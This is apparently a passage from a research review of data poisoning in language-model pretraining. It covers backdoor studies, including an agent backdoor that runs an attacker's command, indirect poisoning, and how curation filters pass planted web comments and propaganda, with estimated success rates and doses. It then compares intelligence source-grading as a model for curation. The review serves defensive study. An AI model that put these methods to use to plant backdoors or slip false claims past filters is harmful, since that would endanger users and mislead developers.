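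The figure of one token in 100,000 is a share of the whole corpus, most of which has nothing to do with medicine. According to the study's supplement, terms for depression, strokes and blood pressure are among the most frequent medical terms in The Pile, and the names of specific medicines are among the rarest. Planted text that is a tiny share of the corpus could therefore make up much of the text about a rarely mentioned drug, just as Pravda could supply most of the pages about an alleged laboratory in Armenia.

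### A backdoor in an agent

AI agents can act as well as produce text, for instance by running commands on the user's computer. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor that makes an agent download and run a program chosen by the attacker. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, with a poison rate of 0.1%. They then post-trained the models only on clean data, starting with example conversations and commands, followed by preference training for safety and automatically scored practice on command-line tasks.

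The backdoor survived all of it. With a trigger that can occur naturally in a user's own request, the largest agent produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries for 92.7% of the test requests. On a single try, the success rate was 50.9%. The team argues that a deployed agent will meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. This is reasonable from the attacker's point of view, but the lower figure better reflects a user's risk on a single request.

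The attack's success rate rose with model size, from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. These are averages over three training runs, and individual runs varied a lot, from 24% to 84% at 1.7 billion parameters. Without the trigger, the agents almost never produced the command, and they did as well as clean models on ordinary tests of ability.

A second trigger worked much less well. It was a rare string that the attacker has to put in front of the agent, for example on a web page, and it succeeded for 10.5% of requests at the largest size. Hu and colleagues used this weaker trigger to test smaller doses, with only one training run for each:

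- At the full rate of 0.1%, the agent produced the command for 20.0% of requests.
- With 50,000 poisoned documents (0.01%), it did so for 0.8%.
- With 2,500 documents (0.0005%), it did so for 1.4%.

The reduced dose cut success from 20.0% to 1.4%. The headline 92.7% result differs in both dose and trigger, so comparing it with 1.4% would not isolate the effect of the dose. The team attributes the unexpected order of the last two results to chance. With a single try, the 1.4% success rate falls to 0.07%, or about one answer in 1,400. The backdoor did partly survive, since the same tasks without the trigger produced no successes, but a single run is weak evidence of how often a backdoor would survive.

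Hu and colleagues tested 250 poisoned documents with five combinations of model size and trigger, and the finished agents never produced the command. The number that was enough to make a pretrained model produce gibberish is therefore not enough for every backdoor. Producing nonsense after a trigger is about the simplest thing a model can learn, whereas this backdoor required a specific command, in a conversation format that the poison did not use, after three stages of further training.

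### Poison without the planted message

In all these experiments, someone who read the poisoned text closely could find the planted behaviour in it. In *Winter Soldier*, however, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) taught models a secret response that appeared nowhere in the training text, a method they call indirect data poisoning.

The attack works because a text affects a model only through the small changes it causes in the weights. The team calculated how the weights would change if a model trained on the secret itself, then searched for other texts that would change them in nearly the same direction. A new model trained on a corpus with enough of those texts learned the secret, even though the secret was not in the corpus. The planted texts made up less than 0.005% of the tokens. The models had 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and the larger ones seemed more sensitive to the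 attack.

Bouaziz and colleagues intended a benign use, in which the owner of a dataset hides such a secret in it and later checks whether someone else's model has trained on the data. The response's tokens are picked at random from a vocabulary of 49,136, so the chance that a clean model ranks any given one among its top 20 guesses is about 1 in 2,500. For the largest model and 20 secret tokens, the probability that a clean model would do as well by luck was about 1 in 10<sup>55</sup>.

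A curator therefore cannot prove that a corpus is safe by searching it for the unwanted output. Fact-checking would not help either, because the poisoned text contains no claims to check. Indirect poisoning is still a crude attack, though. The texts were incoherent, and a standard quality classifier marked all of them as low quality. The attacker also needs to know the target model's design and how it splits text into tokens. The secrets were meaningless random tokens, and nobody has tested whether they survive post-training.

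### Does size protect a model or expose it?

Two of these studies seem to conflict on the effect of model size. At a poison rate of 0.1%, Graf and colleagues found that about 40% of a planted preference survived instruction tuning in their smallest model, but less than 15% in their two largest. Hu and colleagues found that larger models had much stronger backdoors after post-training.

The two studies conflict partly because they measured different things. Graf and colleagues compared the same preference before and after tuning. In Hu and colleagues' agents, the backdoor barely appeared before post-training because the models had not yet learned the test's conversation format. At 1.7 billion parameters, its rate rose from 2.9% after pretraining to 55.9% after the first stage of post-training. That stage also taught the agents to issue commands, which the backdoor requires. Hu and colleagues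 suspect that larger models are better at retaining the backdoor through post-training, but larger models may also have learned it better during pretraining, or may be more competent agents.

The trigger probably explains more. Instruction tuning changes how a model answers ordinary questions of all kinds, including one about Boeing and Airbus. Clean post-training does not teach the model what to do when it sees a trigger, so the backdoor can survive. A larger model might also be better at changing its everyday answers without changing its response to the trigger, but no experiment has tested this.

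Even a backdoor with a trigger may not survive later training. Safety training removed Zhang and colleagues' backdoor for harmful requests, and training the model to answer German questions in English removed the language switch. In both cases, the later training taught the opposite of the planted behaviour. The backdoors that lasted were for gibberish, repeated instructions and the attacker's command, which ordinary post-training was not specifically aimed at correcting.

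Zhang and colleagues put preferences and backdoors into models of the same sizes and gave them the same post-training. The preferences persisted and model size made no clear difference, which also makes it hard to say that planted preferences fade in large models. Only the backdoor for repeating instructions grew stronger in larger models. The team cautions that its models had too little training to show a reliable pattern. Its post-training also differed from Graf and colleagues'.

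Other evidence on model size comes from poison added after pretraining. In *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025) taught two small Llama models to give toxic answers to prompts in African American Vernacular English, and the larger model was affected more. They also cite Bowen and colleagues (2024), who found that a model with 72 billion parameters learned hidden backdoors more easily than one with 1.5 billion. This suggests that large models pick up poison readily, but it doesn't show how much poison they would retain from pretraining.

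Developers currently have no good reason to expect a model's size to protect it against backdoors. Size may offer some protection against planted preferences, but the evidence comes from one study whose largest model had 1.3 billion parameters. An experiment that planted both a preference and a backdoor in the same models, across a much wider range of sizes, would largely settle how size affects each.

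### What nobody has tested at full scale

The largest model in these pretraining experiments had 13 billion parameters and trained on 260 billion tokens. Llama 3.1 405B, the ageing model in DFRLab's audit, has about 31 times as many parameters. Hu and colleagues expect the most capable models to be at least as vulnerable as the ones they tested, but they are extrapolating from three model sizes.

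The experiments also left out some steps in commercial training, such as midtraining, a stage many developers now use between pretraining and post-training that concentrates on high-quality text. Midtraining might weaken a backdoor, as clean pretraining did with the language switch, or it might make no difference. The experiments also didn't test more complicated behaviour. A coding agent that quietly adds a security flaw tailored to each program it edits would be far more dangerous than one that repeats a fixed command, but it might also take far more poison to create.

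For propaganda, the most important missing number is how many documents it takes to make a finished chatbot assert a false claim.

Developers could answer some of these questions themselves. Zhang and colleagues suggest that they plant harmless backdoors in their own large training runs, at several poison rates, and check which ones remain at the end.

In the table below, "points" are percentage-point differences from a clean model. Hu and colleagues' percentages are for at least one success in 32 tries.

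| Study | Aim of the poison | Model size | Amount of poison | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Gibberish at a trigger | 604M–7B | 0.1% | Sample outputs only | Up to 100% of prompts; still clear at 0.001% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Harmful answers at a trigger | 604M–7B | 0.1% | Sample outputs only | No measurable effect on safety |
| Zhang and colleagues | Product preferences and false facts | 604M–7B | 0.1% | Sample outputs only | Consistent bias |
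| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish at a trigger | 600M–13B | 250 documents (0.00016–0.0035%) | Worked at every size | Not tested |
| Souly and colleagues | Switch to German at a trigger | 6.9B | Varied, in a short extra training run | Nearly 100% | Nearly 0% after targeted training |
| Graf and colleagues | Brand preferences | 1.3B | 0.001–0.1% | +11.2 to +19.0 points | +2.3 to +3.3 points |
| Hu and colleagues | Attacker's command, everyday trigger | 4B | 0.1% | 30.2% | 92.7% |
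| Hu and colleagues | Attacker's command, rare trigger | 4B | 2,500 documents (0.0005%) | 0.1% | 1.4%, one run |
| Hu and colleagues | Attacker's command, either trigger | 0.6B–4B | 250 documents | Not reported | 0% in all five runs |
| Bouaziz and colleagues | Secret response absent from the corpus | 135M–1.4B | Under 0.005% | Learned | Not tested |

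## What do training-data filters catch?

In the training experiments, researchers put poison directly into the data. On the real web, poison must first get through curation, which discards most of what a crawl collects. Developers built their filters to improve models' test scores, and these filters also remove poison that looks like junk. But none of the standard steps checks whether a sentence is true or why somebody wrote it, so a false claim in decent English on a decent page has a fair chance of getting through.

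### The steps in Dolma 3

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, publishes unusually detailed accounts of how it curates training data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the institute turned 104 Common Crawl releases, about 252.6 billion pages, into the web part of the Dolma 3 dataset. The first round of filtering cost about $11,300 in rented computing, or a dollar for every 22 million, which is too little to pay for a careful reading of each page.

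| Step | What it removes | Share of the original pages |
|---|---|---|
| Address blocklist | Spam and adult sites | 0.9% |
| Length rules | Very short and very long pages | 40.4% |
| Symbol rules | Pages with too many symbols or too few letters | 22.1% |
| Repetition rules | Pages that repeat themselves | 12.5% |
| Line rules | Lines such as "items in cart", and pages with little else | 2.8% |
| Language identification | Pages not in English | 2.4% |
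| Sentence rules | Pages with few sentences or many odd ones | 3.7% |
| Deduplication | Copies and near-copies | About 11.5% |
| Quality cut | The lowest-scoring pages on each topic | 40% of what is left |

Only the blocklist considers where a page came from. It checks the address for banned words, and it targets spam and pornography. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes another large open corpus, whose blocklist covers adult sites. A propaganda site gets past such a list unless someone has added it. A comment planted on a harmless site, such as a sailing blog, also gets past because it has that site's address, which nobody has reason to block.

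The rules on length, symbols and repetition remove three-quarters of all pages. They measure form, so they can catch gibberish but not lies. Some developers are now loosening them, with good reason, since a rule against symbols also removes mathematics. *CuraWeb* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Chinese company Meituan loosened the rules for its own corpus and kept 87.3% of its pages, where the usual rules would have kept 32.6%. Any poisoned text that the strict rules caught by accident now goes on to the later steps.

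Language identification removes most of the Pravda network's translations from an English corpus, although it doesn't test whether text is true either. Developers who work in smaller languages don't get this protection. Graf and colleagues warn that an attacker could more easily saturate a language that has little web text.

Deduplication is more of a nuisance to a campaign like Pravda's. Dolma 3 keeps one copy of each identical page and, from each group of near-identical pages, the most recently crawled. It then cuts long passages that recur across the corpus. The aim is to avoid wasting training time on repeats. Dozens of English copies of a Pravda story might shrink to one, but that one is just as false as the others. (Whether the copies reveal a common origin is a separate question, which deduplication does not try to answer.)

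FineWeb deduplicates each crawl separately, so an article that appears in many crawls, as RT's "biolabs" story did, may stay in the corpus many times. When Penedo and colleagues tried deduplicating across all the crawls, the 10% of text that survived in one old crawl was worse than the 90% removed, with more advertisements and lists of keywords. Deduplication can favor junk because a lot of it exists only once, while good pages tend to be copied and collected again.

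### What quality classifiers reward

A quality classifier is a small program trained on examples to tell good pages from ordinary ones. Dolma 3's good examples are mostly conversations with chatbots, plus answers from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. Its ordinary examples are a sample of web pages. A page therefore scores well if it reads like a helpful explanation, and a page explaining why Varnholm never freezes could be written that way.

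The classifier's scores also determine how many times a page appears in the training data. Ettinger and colleagues sorted pages into 24 topics, dropped the lowest-scoring 40% of each, and repeated the highest-scoring pages, up to seven times for the top 5%. If a planted page scored in the top 5%, the developer would repeat it too, and the attacker would not have to plant the extra copies.

Developers choose these classifiers by how well the resulting models score on tests. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) trained models on pages selected by different filters and gave each model the same tests. The model scored 41.0 when the classifier's examples of good text were Explain Like I'm Five posts and chatbot-style instructions, compared with 35.7 when they came from Wikipedia. In a smaller comparison, selecting pages by PageRank, which measures how heavily other pages link to a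 page, gave a score of 26.1, worse than the 27.5 without any selection. Of the filters they tried, PageRank comes closest to measuring a source's reputation. But the tests covered things like textbook knowledge and common sense, so they would not have shown whether filtering by reputation keeps out propaganda.

For an educational version of FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues had a Llama model rate 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They then trained a classifier to imitate the ratings and used it to keep 1.3 trillion of 15 trillion tokens. The selection favoured pages on history, culture and politics, subjects that propagandists also like to write about. Meituan's newer pipeline gives every page nine scores, including ones for writing, logic, knowledge and safety, but none for factual accuracy or for who published the page.

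*Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) tested whether a quality filter's scores track factual reliability. The study rebuilt the filter for GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, and ran it on about 17,600 articles from news outlets rated high or low for factuality. The scores of the two groups did not differ significantly. The filter scored how articles were written, and unreliable outlets can write like reliable ones. It was trained on Wikipedia, books and pages that Reddit users linked to, so the result may not apply exactly to Dolma 3, but training a classifier on chatbot conversations seems unlikely to teach it to check facts.

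### A planted comment's chances

Graf and colleagues estimated how likely a planted comment is to get all the way into a corpus, with an analysis they call HALFLIFE. It multiplies three probabilities:

P(included) = P(injectable) × P(captured | injectable) × P(not filtered | captured, injectable)

The vertical bar means "given that". The first probability is that a crawled page accepts text from outsiders. The second is that the crawl and the text extraction keep the planted text, and the third is that the page then passes the filters. For comments and the Dolma 3 pipeline, the figures are:

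0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or about 0.13%

The last figure, 5.5%, is the product of three pass rates. The rules passed 28.8% of the pages, the English filters passed 40.4% of those, and the quality classifier passed 47.1% of the pages that remained. Deduplication made no difference in this test.

Most web pages fail the filters whether or not they contain planted comments, so the 5.5% pass rate doesn't show that the filters catch such comments. By Ettinger and colleagues' figures, about 15% of all the pages in Dolma 3's crawls passed the rules and the language filter. The quality cut keeps 60% of those, so an ordinary page had roughly a 9% chance of passing, before accounting for deduplication. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, and Graf and colleagues found that replacing those comments with planted ones had no significant effect.

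One of their test comments, which claimed that there is no gravity in Australia, passed every filter. The team also had a language model revise its comments over several rounds, with feedback on which ones had passed, but the share that passed did not rise significantly. That makes sense if the rest of the page largely determines the result.

Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% is more than Wikipedia's 0.067% share of Dolma 3. The comparison is a little loose, because the first figure is a share of crawled pages and the second a share of the finished pool. Page counts make a clearer comparison. In the crawls behind Dolma 3, 0.13% is about 340 million pages, and deduplication at the corpus's average rate would leave about 85 million. Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks supply only 6.7 million documents.

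That is an upper limit that no attacker could reach, because it would require commenting on every page with a comment section in more than eleven years of crawls. A campaign that reached one monthly release of two billion pages could get at most about 2.7 million pages into the corpus, fewer than Wikipedia has. Counting documents also overstates the attack's size, since the planted comments averaged 38 words and a Wikipedia article in Dolma 3 averages roughly 400.

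But an attacker may not need to outnumber Wikipedia. At these odds, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 random pages, about 6,300 of them with a comment section, to get 250 planted documents into the corpus. Graf and colleagues think automated posting could easily do this.

The 0.13% estimate is probably too high. The first probability, 3.4%, counts every page on which the team detected comments, whether or not a stranger could post there. When the team broke these pages down by comment software, only about 23% accepted comments without an account. If an attacker used only those pages, the estimate would fall to about 0.03%. Moderators and spam filters would lower it further, but the team could not measure their effect because stored pages contain no record of it.

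Graf and colleagues tried real posting only on their own test sites and ran only one set of filters. A commercial developer with its own crawler and stricter or looser filters could get a quite different figure.

### Advertisements and rewritten pages

HALFLIFE puts the chance of poisoning training data through advertisements at practically zero, even though an advertiser can pay to put text on thousands of sites without asking their owners. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in stored pages and found no text advertisements. In 93% of the slots, they found only an empty placeholder for a script to fill.

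Some crawlers do run scripts, so the team repeated the check on 10,000 pages loaded in a real browser. Most of the slots now filled, but three-quarters of them showed the advertisement in a sealed frame whose contents are not part of the page's text. The few slots with readable text contained Google's topic suggestions or stray computer code. Advertising networks isolate advertisements for their own reasons, so the protection for training data is accidental, as it was with Glassbridge's choice of web template.

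The finding applies only to automatically placed advertisements. Graf and colleagues left out sponsored articles, which appear on the page as ordinary text. The press release that DFRLab recovered from Llama suggests that text someone paid to distribute can get into a model.

In a newer step called rewriting, a language model rephrases web pages in cleaner prose before another model trains on them. Graf and colleagues planted four kinds of poison in pages that had already passed the filters, then had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

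| Planted text | Survived rewriting |
|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | 1.2% of pages |
| Repeated instructions after a trigger | 1.0% |
| Harmful answers after a trigger | Trigger 6.7%, answer 70.0% |
| Claims that one brand is better than another | 65.3% |

Rewriting removes odd strings because they look like mistakes, so it is a fairly good defence against backdoors with strange triggers, though developers adopted it for other reasons. It may work less well against a trigger made of everyday words, like the one Hu and colleagues used. It is a poor defence against propaganda, because a paraphrase is supposed to keep the content, and two-thirds of the planted claims survived. Rewriting could even help the propagandist, since the surviving claims were now in the style of an encyclopedia, without the clumsy phrasing that might have made a reader suspicious.

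Dolma 3 does not rewrite its pretraining pages this way, but Olmo 3's midtraining includes something similar. Ettinger and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini turn posts and replies from academic Reddit forums into multiple-choice questions, which supplied 5.9% of the midtraining text. One stranger's reply can therefore become the correct answer to a question. Choosing academic forums probably reduces errors, but the questions no longer show who gave the answer or whether anyone disagreed.

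### Screening for propaganda and poison

A developer can also search specifically for planted text. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes how Tilde, a Latvian company, did this for a model that covers 34 European languages. Tilde first blocked websites that are banned in the EU for spreading propaganda, but still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda in the remaining Russian text. It then sorted the Russian pages into 200 groups by vocabulary and deleted the groups whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

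This very blunt method must have deleted honest Russian-language reporting on the war along with the propaganda, and it doesn't catch false claims on other subjects. But Tilde did at least consider who publishes a page and why, which is not part of the standard steps.

A curator can also tolerate an imprecise filter better than an analyst could. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1% of clean pages. Dolma 3's deduplicated web pool has 9.7 billion pages, so the detector would flag about 97 million clean ones, possibly to find 250 poisoned ones. No analyst could investigate that many pages, but a curator who already planned to drop 40% of the pool for style could delete them all with little effect. The deletions do harm when they all remove pages on one subject, as Tilde's did.

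The bigger problem is the poison that filters miss. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 clean ones and tested several anomaly detectors and a language model as judge. Most of the set-ups found none of the poison, even though the detectors' cut-off was set to match the true share of poisoned examples. The poisoned examples read like ordinary exercises, so little set them apart. These were post-training examples, which are short and uniform. Web pages vary far more, which probably makes anomalies even harder to spot.

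*TraceGuard* (2026) reports better results for images with captions. The method is based on the idea that poisoned items must share some pattern to push a model in the same direction, so it searches the whole corpus for such patterns. It suppressed a range of attacks across 19 set-ups, but it also discarded good data from unpoisoned corpora, and attackers who adapt to it remain a problem. It is still an open question whether the idea works on a web-sized text corpus.

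It is now possible to have a language model judge every document in at least part of a corpus. Dolma 3 includes academic PDFs, and Ettinger and colleagues had a model read the first page of each of about 156 million of them to look for private information. They could also have used the same model to assess who wrote each document and why. However, the web pool has about 60 times as many documents, and a check of first pages would have missed the gravity comment.

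Outsiders can't easily tell how much of this the largest AI companies do. Penedo and colleagues wrote in 2024 that developers often treat their curation methods as "closely guarded trade secrets". Li, Fang and colleagues found that even the makers of Llama, Mistral and Gemma, whose weights anyone can download, described their training data only in broad terms, if at all. Meta is known to use the ordinary filtering steps, but these don't show whether it also screens for poison. Even the very open account of Olmo 3 lists no screen for poison among its web filters.

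A company may have good reason to keep its filters secret, because attackers can practise on a published filter. Graf and colleagues name this as a particular risk for open developers. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from telling whether a company has a good screen or none. A developer could address this by putting harmless test passages through its own pipeline, as HALFLIFE does, and publishing how many survived but not the filters themselves.

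## How do intelligence analysts grade a source, and do the grades work?

Training-data filters mostly score how a page is written, while intelligence analysts ask who is behind a report and whether it is likely to be true. NATO analysts record the two answers separately, as a letter and a number, using a system called the Admiralty Code. The British Admiralty's Naval Intelligence Division developed it during the Second World War.

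Experiments since the 1960s have found that officers tend to pick the credibility number that matches the reliability letter, and that they disagree widely about what the grades mean. But two grades can still show that a trusted source has made an unlikely claim, which a single quality score cannot.

### A letter and a number

| Source reliability | Information credibility |
|---|---|
| A: Completely reliable | 1: Confirmed by other sources |
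| B: Usually reliable | 2: Probably true |
| C: Fairly reliable | 3: Possibly true |
| D: Not usually reliable | 4: Doubtful |
| E: Unreliable | 5: Improbable |
| F: Reliability cannot be judged | 6: Truth cannot be judged |

*The effect of source reliability and information credibility on judgments of information* (Kelly, Budescu and colleagues, 2025) explains how NATO defines the grades. The letter reflects how reliable the source has been in the past. The number applies to a single report and depends mainly on how well it fits with other evidence. A report gets a 1 if an independent source confirms it, and a 5 if it flatly contradicts earlier information. Analysts are supposed to assign the two grades independently.

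An analyst grades a source F when it has no record, and grades a claim 6 when there is nothing to compare it with. Both grades indicate missing information rather than poor quality, so a source graded F may turn out to be excellent.

Suppose an analyst has to grade reports from three invented websites about the port of Varnholm:

- The national ice service, whose forecasts have been right for decades, predicts that the harbour will stay frozen until June, two months later than in any winter on record. The source is an A, but the forecast conflicts with everything known about the harbour, so the report is A4.
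- The port's own website has often advertised open water when arriving ships found ice. This week it announces that the harbour has frozen, and satellite pictures show the same. The report is D1.
- A site called Northern Harbour News appeared three weeks ago and names no authors. It reports that the port is laying heating pipes under its quays. Nobody else has mentioned any pipes, and nobody has denied them. The report is F6.

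The first two grades are uncomfortable to give. The ice service is usually right, so an analyst is tempted to change its 4 to a 2. F6 is easy to give, but the reader learns from it only that the analyst doesn't know.

The stranger's comment on the sailing blog needs its own grade. The blogger may have earned a B over the years, but the comment is F5 because the stranger has no track record (F) and the ice records contradict the claim (5).

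### What American rules add

ODNI's Intelligence Community Directive 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* (2015), requires American analysts to describe their sources in words. It calls for a "source descriptor", a short account of whatever affects a source's quality or credibility. This can include the source's access to the facts, motives, bias and expertise, the age of the information, and "possible denial and deception", meaning that somebody may be hiding the truth or planting falsehoods.

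A descriptor for Northern Harbour News might read "new website, no named authors, no known earlier reporting, possibly publicity for the port". This is more useful than a grade of F6 because it gives the reader something to check.

ODNI also tells analysts to cite the most original source they can use. It strongly encourages them to summarize their sources as a group, covering the sources' strengths and weaknesses, which ones matter most to the conclusions, and which support or contradict one another. If a source may change or vanish, as web pages do, the agency must keep a record of it for at least a year.

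In December 2024 ODNI issued a more specific standard, ICS 206-01, on citing public, commercial and open-source material. It replaced a 2017 version that was not public, according to Federal News Network. Under the new standard, agencies should minimise the sharing of "unevaluated" open-source data, a category that would include nearly everything in a web crawl.

Under the standard, as quoted by Pangea Research, analysts who get material from a reseller must say who created or owns the original, where it is hosted, and what anyone has changed since. ODNI's *IC Policy Framework for Commercially Available Information* (2024) also directs agencies to make reasonable efforts to find the original sources of commercial data and to assess its quality. An AI developer who followed these rules could not cite only "Common Crawl" as a source, because Common Crawl only copied the pages.

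The new standard also covers the output of AI tools, which the 2017 version did not mention. An analyst who uses such a tool must give readers enough detail to judge what it contributed. *ICS 206–01*, a checklist by the blogger Zubic, lists the tool's name, the model version and settings, measures of its performance, and the origin of its training data. Pangea Research compares a tool's training data to a human source's access to the facts, and the tool's accuracy rate to the source's reliability.

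The comparison is sensible, but an analyst who uses a commercial chatbot will have trouble filling in the entry for training data, since most developers keep that data secret. An accuracy rate can also mislead, since a model with a backdoor may still be highly accurate.

### Do officers use two scales or one?

Baker, McKendry and Mace (1968) studied the grades that soldiers gave to short reports during a US Army field exercise. Samet (1975) summarises their results in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*. Fewer than half of the reports had grades. Of the grades, 87% paired a letter with its matching number (A with 1, B with 2, and so on), and 74% were B2, so the grades did little to distinguish one graded report from another.

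In a follow-up, Baker and Mace compared the grades given by officers on an intelligence course with the textbook answers. The officers' letter grades differed from the textbook about 15% of the time and their number grades 49% of the time. A flow chart of simple questions meant to lead them to the right grade did not help.

Samet then tested 37 Army captains who had nearly finished their intelligence training. He told them a report's letter and asked how likely each number was, then did the reverse. Ten captains treated the scales as independent, giving all six numbers the same chance whatever the letter. The other 27 expected the grades to match, with a C source most likely to come with a 3. When Samet asked directly, 24 of the 37 said they could not truly make the two judgements independently.

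The 27 captains had a point, even though the Army manual called for independent ratings. Reliable sources produce more true reports than unreliable ones, so the letter and number ratings should correlate across many reports. If they didn't, a source's record would be useless for judging its reports. Samet similarly argues that, without other information, the best estimate of a report's truth is the reliability of its source.

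An officer can still judge the source and the report separately by checking the report against other evidence before choosing the number. The 87% figure doesn't show whether Baker's soldiers did this. They may have had good sources who told the truth, or they may have simply chosen the number to match the letter. The 74% figure is harder to defend, because even if every B2 was justified, a grade that hardly ever varies gives the reader very little information.

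### What does "fairly reliable" mean?

Samet also asked the captains to turn the grades into probabilities. On average, they thought a report from a "fairly reliable" source had a 57% chance of being true, but individual answers ranged from 40% to 80%. The range for "possibly true" was the same. An officer who writes C3 may therefore mean that the report is more likely wrong than right, while a colleague takes it to mean the report is probably true. At least one captain gave a report from a "not usually reliable" source a 70% chance of being true.

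The captains agreed much more closely on the order of the grades. Samet had them assign a probability to each of the 25 combinations of A to E with 1 to 5, then compared the resulting rankings between each pair of captains. The average correlation was 0.89, where 1 would be perfect agreement. So the code shows fairly well which of two reports is better, but it is a poor guide to how good either one is.

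The captains also gave the number much more weight than the letter. Lowering the letter by two steps reduced their estimates about as much as lowering the number by one. They gave E1, a confirmed report from an unreliable source, a 75% chance of being true on average, and A5, an improbable report from a completely reliable source, only 38%. If they could know only one grade, 35 of the 37 would choose the number.

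Individual captains gave similar probabilities when they repeated the exercise two weeks later, but they were less consistent across different tasks. In one task, they read a graded report about each of two camps and chose which camp was more likely to be attacked. Kelly and colleagues report that about a third of these choices did not fit the probabilities the same captain had given, either because those probabilities favored the other camp or because they were tied.

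### When the letter and the number disagree

Mandel and colleagues (2023) tested whether conflicting grades such as A5 and E1 make analysts less consistent. In two small experiments, intelligence analysts saw the same grades twice and estimated each time how likely the information was to be accurate. Their two answers differed more when the letter and number conflicted. This weakens the case for the two-part code, because its advantage over a single grade is that it can show such conflicts.

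Three of the four researchers then joined Megan Kelly in a larger study, which overturned much of the earlier result. They tested 74 Canadian and British analysts and 175 members of the public. Participants saw only the grades, without any reports, and rated them from 0 to 100 for accuracy, informativeness and how likely they would be to use the information. They rated the same grades again later in the session. Both groups were most consistent on grades that conflicted a little, such as A3. The analysts were least consistent on the matching grades A1 and E5.

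The results differ mainly because the two studies scored inconsistency differently. People rate A1 near the top of the scale and E5 near the bottom, and a second answer near either end has little room to differ from the first. The 2023 scoring rule therefore favoured matching grades. The new rule is mildly biased the other way, against answers near the ends. When the researchers applied it to the 2023 data, the earlier effect disappeared.

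A fairer comparison uses only grades with middling ratings. In the 2023 data, the average inconsistency was 0.16 for C3, 0.21 for A5 and 0.24 for E1. Only the difference between C3 and E1 was statistically significant. Conflicting grades may make people slightly less consistent, but Kelly and colleagues call the evidence inconclusive.

The analysts and the public gave similar results, although 62% of the analysts already knew the scales and only 13% of the public did. Knowing the scales apparently made little difference to how people interpreted them.

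The wording of the question mattered more. When participants rated how trustworthy the *information* was, they generally gave more weight to the letter, which describes the source. When they rated its accuracy, they usually weighted the two grades about equally. A person or language model asked to score web pages for "trustworthiness" may therefore score the publisher's reputation. The accuracy ratings also best predicted whether people would use the information.

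### Would more graders help?

Using several graders reduces inconsistency. Marcoci and colleagues (2019) studied a related task, scoring the analytic quality of finished intelligence reports, and found that single raters were unreliable but groups did better. Averaging cancels out mistakes that differ from person to person, but not those that everyone makes, such as a habit of giving the grade B2.

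These experiments measured whether people agree with one another, with themselves or with a textbook. None tested whether reports with better grades are true more often, which is what a commander most needs to know. A grading system could do badly on all three kinds of agreement and still be better than nothing. Even if graders all agreed, they could be wrong.

Samet wanted to replace the two grades with a single probability based on all the evidence, and 21 of the 37 captains favoured a single scale. A probability can be checked later, because about 70% of the reports rated at 70% should turn out to be true. Samet expected raters to find this very hard to achieve. He would still have kept a record of each source's reliability to help manage collection, and he suggested separate records for different subjects.

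### What a second grade would give a curator

Most curation pipelines give a page a single quality score. Grading the source and the claim separately would help curators distinguish problems that need different remedies. If a good site carries one false comment, the curator should cut the comment and keep the site. If a propaganda site correctly reports a football result, the page does little harm, but the site still needs watching. A single score might rate both pages as middling, and the curator could not tell from it which remedy each one needs.

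A grade for each site would also be easy to correct. When investigators expose a site as a front, the curator can regrade all its pages by changing one letter, without reading them. But this works only for text that the site's owner controls. The stranger's comment would get the sailing blog's B unless the pipeline recognised comments and graded them separately.

Assigning the number takes far more work than assigning the letter, because a person or program has to find the claims on each page and compare them with other evidence. Samet's captains overwhelmingly preferred the number, so the grade that is easier for a curator to assign is probably the less useful one. A reasonable compromise would be to grade all the larger sites roughly and check individual claims only on subjects where somebody has a motive to lie.

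Unlike people, a program can be made to give the same page the same grade every time. But its mistakes are then consistent too, so an attacker who finds one can exploit it repeatedly. Averaging the grades of several programs would help if they made different mistakes, but classifiers trained on the same examples may well make the same ones.

A curator might prefer the categories proposed by Icard, which Kelly and colleagues mention. They class a source as honest, imprecise or dishonest, and its content as true, indeterminate or false. The Admiralty Code gives a careless source and a lying one the same D. The difference matters for training data because a careless site's errors vary, while a liar's tend to push the model towards one conclusion.

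### What if nearly every site is an F?

Hardly anyone has checked the past claims of most websites, so a curator who used the Admiralty Code honestly would have to give most of them an F. The code offers little guidance on how to handle sources with that grade. Samet complained that F and 6 made it easy for analysts to avoid difficult evaluations.

Intelligence agencies now have a similar problem, because they take in too much data for anyone to write a source descriptor for each item. According to an essay in The Cipher Brief, American tradecraft standards were designed for scarce, secret information, but by 2023 the agency that handles satellite imagery was taking in 70,000 new data points per second.

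Throwing out every F site would remove many honest blogs and new local newspapers, and might leave very little text in smaller languages. Treating F as average would be too generous, because the owner of an E site can move the same material to a new address and get an F. Moving is worthwhile as long as an F is worth more than an E, but making the two worth the same would treat every honest new site as if it were known to be unreliable.

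When a curator can't judge the source, it is better to decide by comparing the claim with what other sources say. An unknown blog's recipe for leek soup, roughly an F2, can go into the corpus because it resembles plenty of other recipes. An F6 page deserves much more suspicion, because the curator knows nothing about the source and has nothing to compare the claim with. Propagandists produce such pages when they fill a data void. A curator who had never heard of the Pravda network would see its first article about an alleged laboratory in Armenia as an F6.

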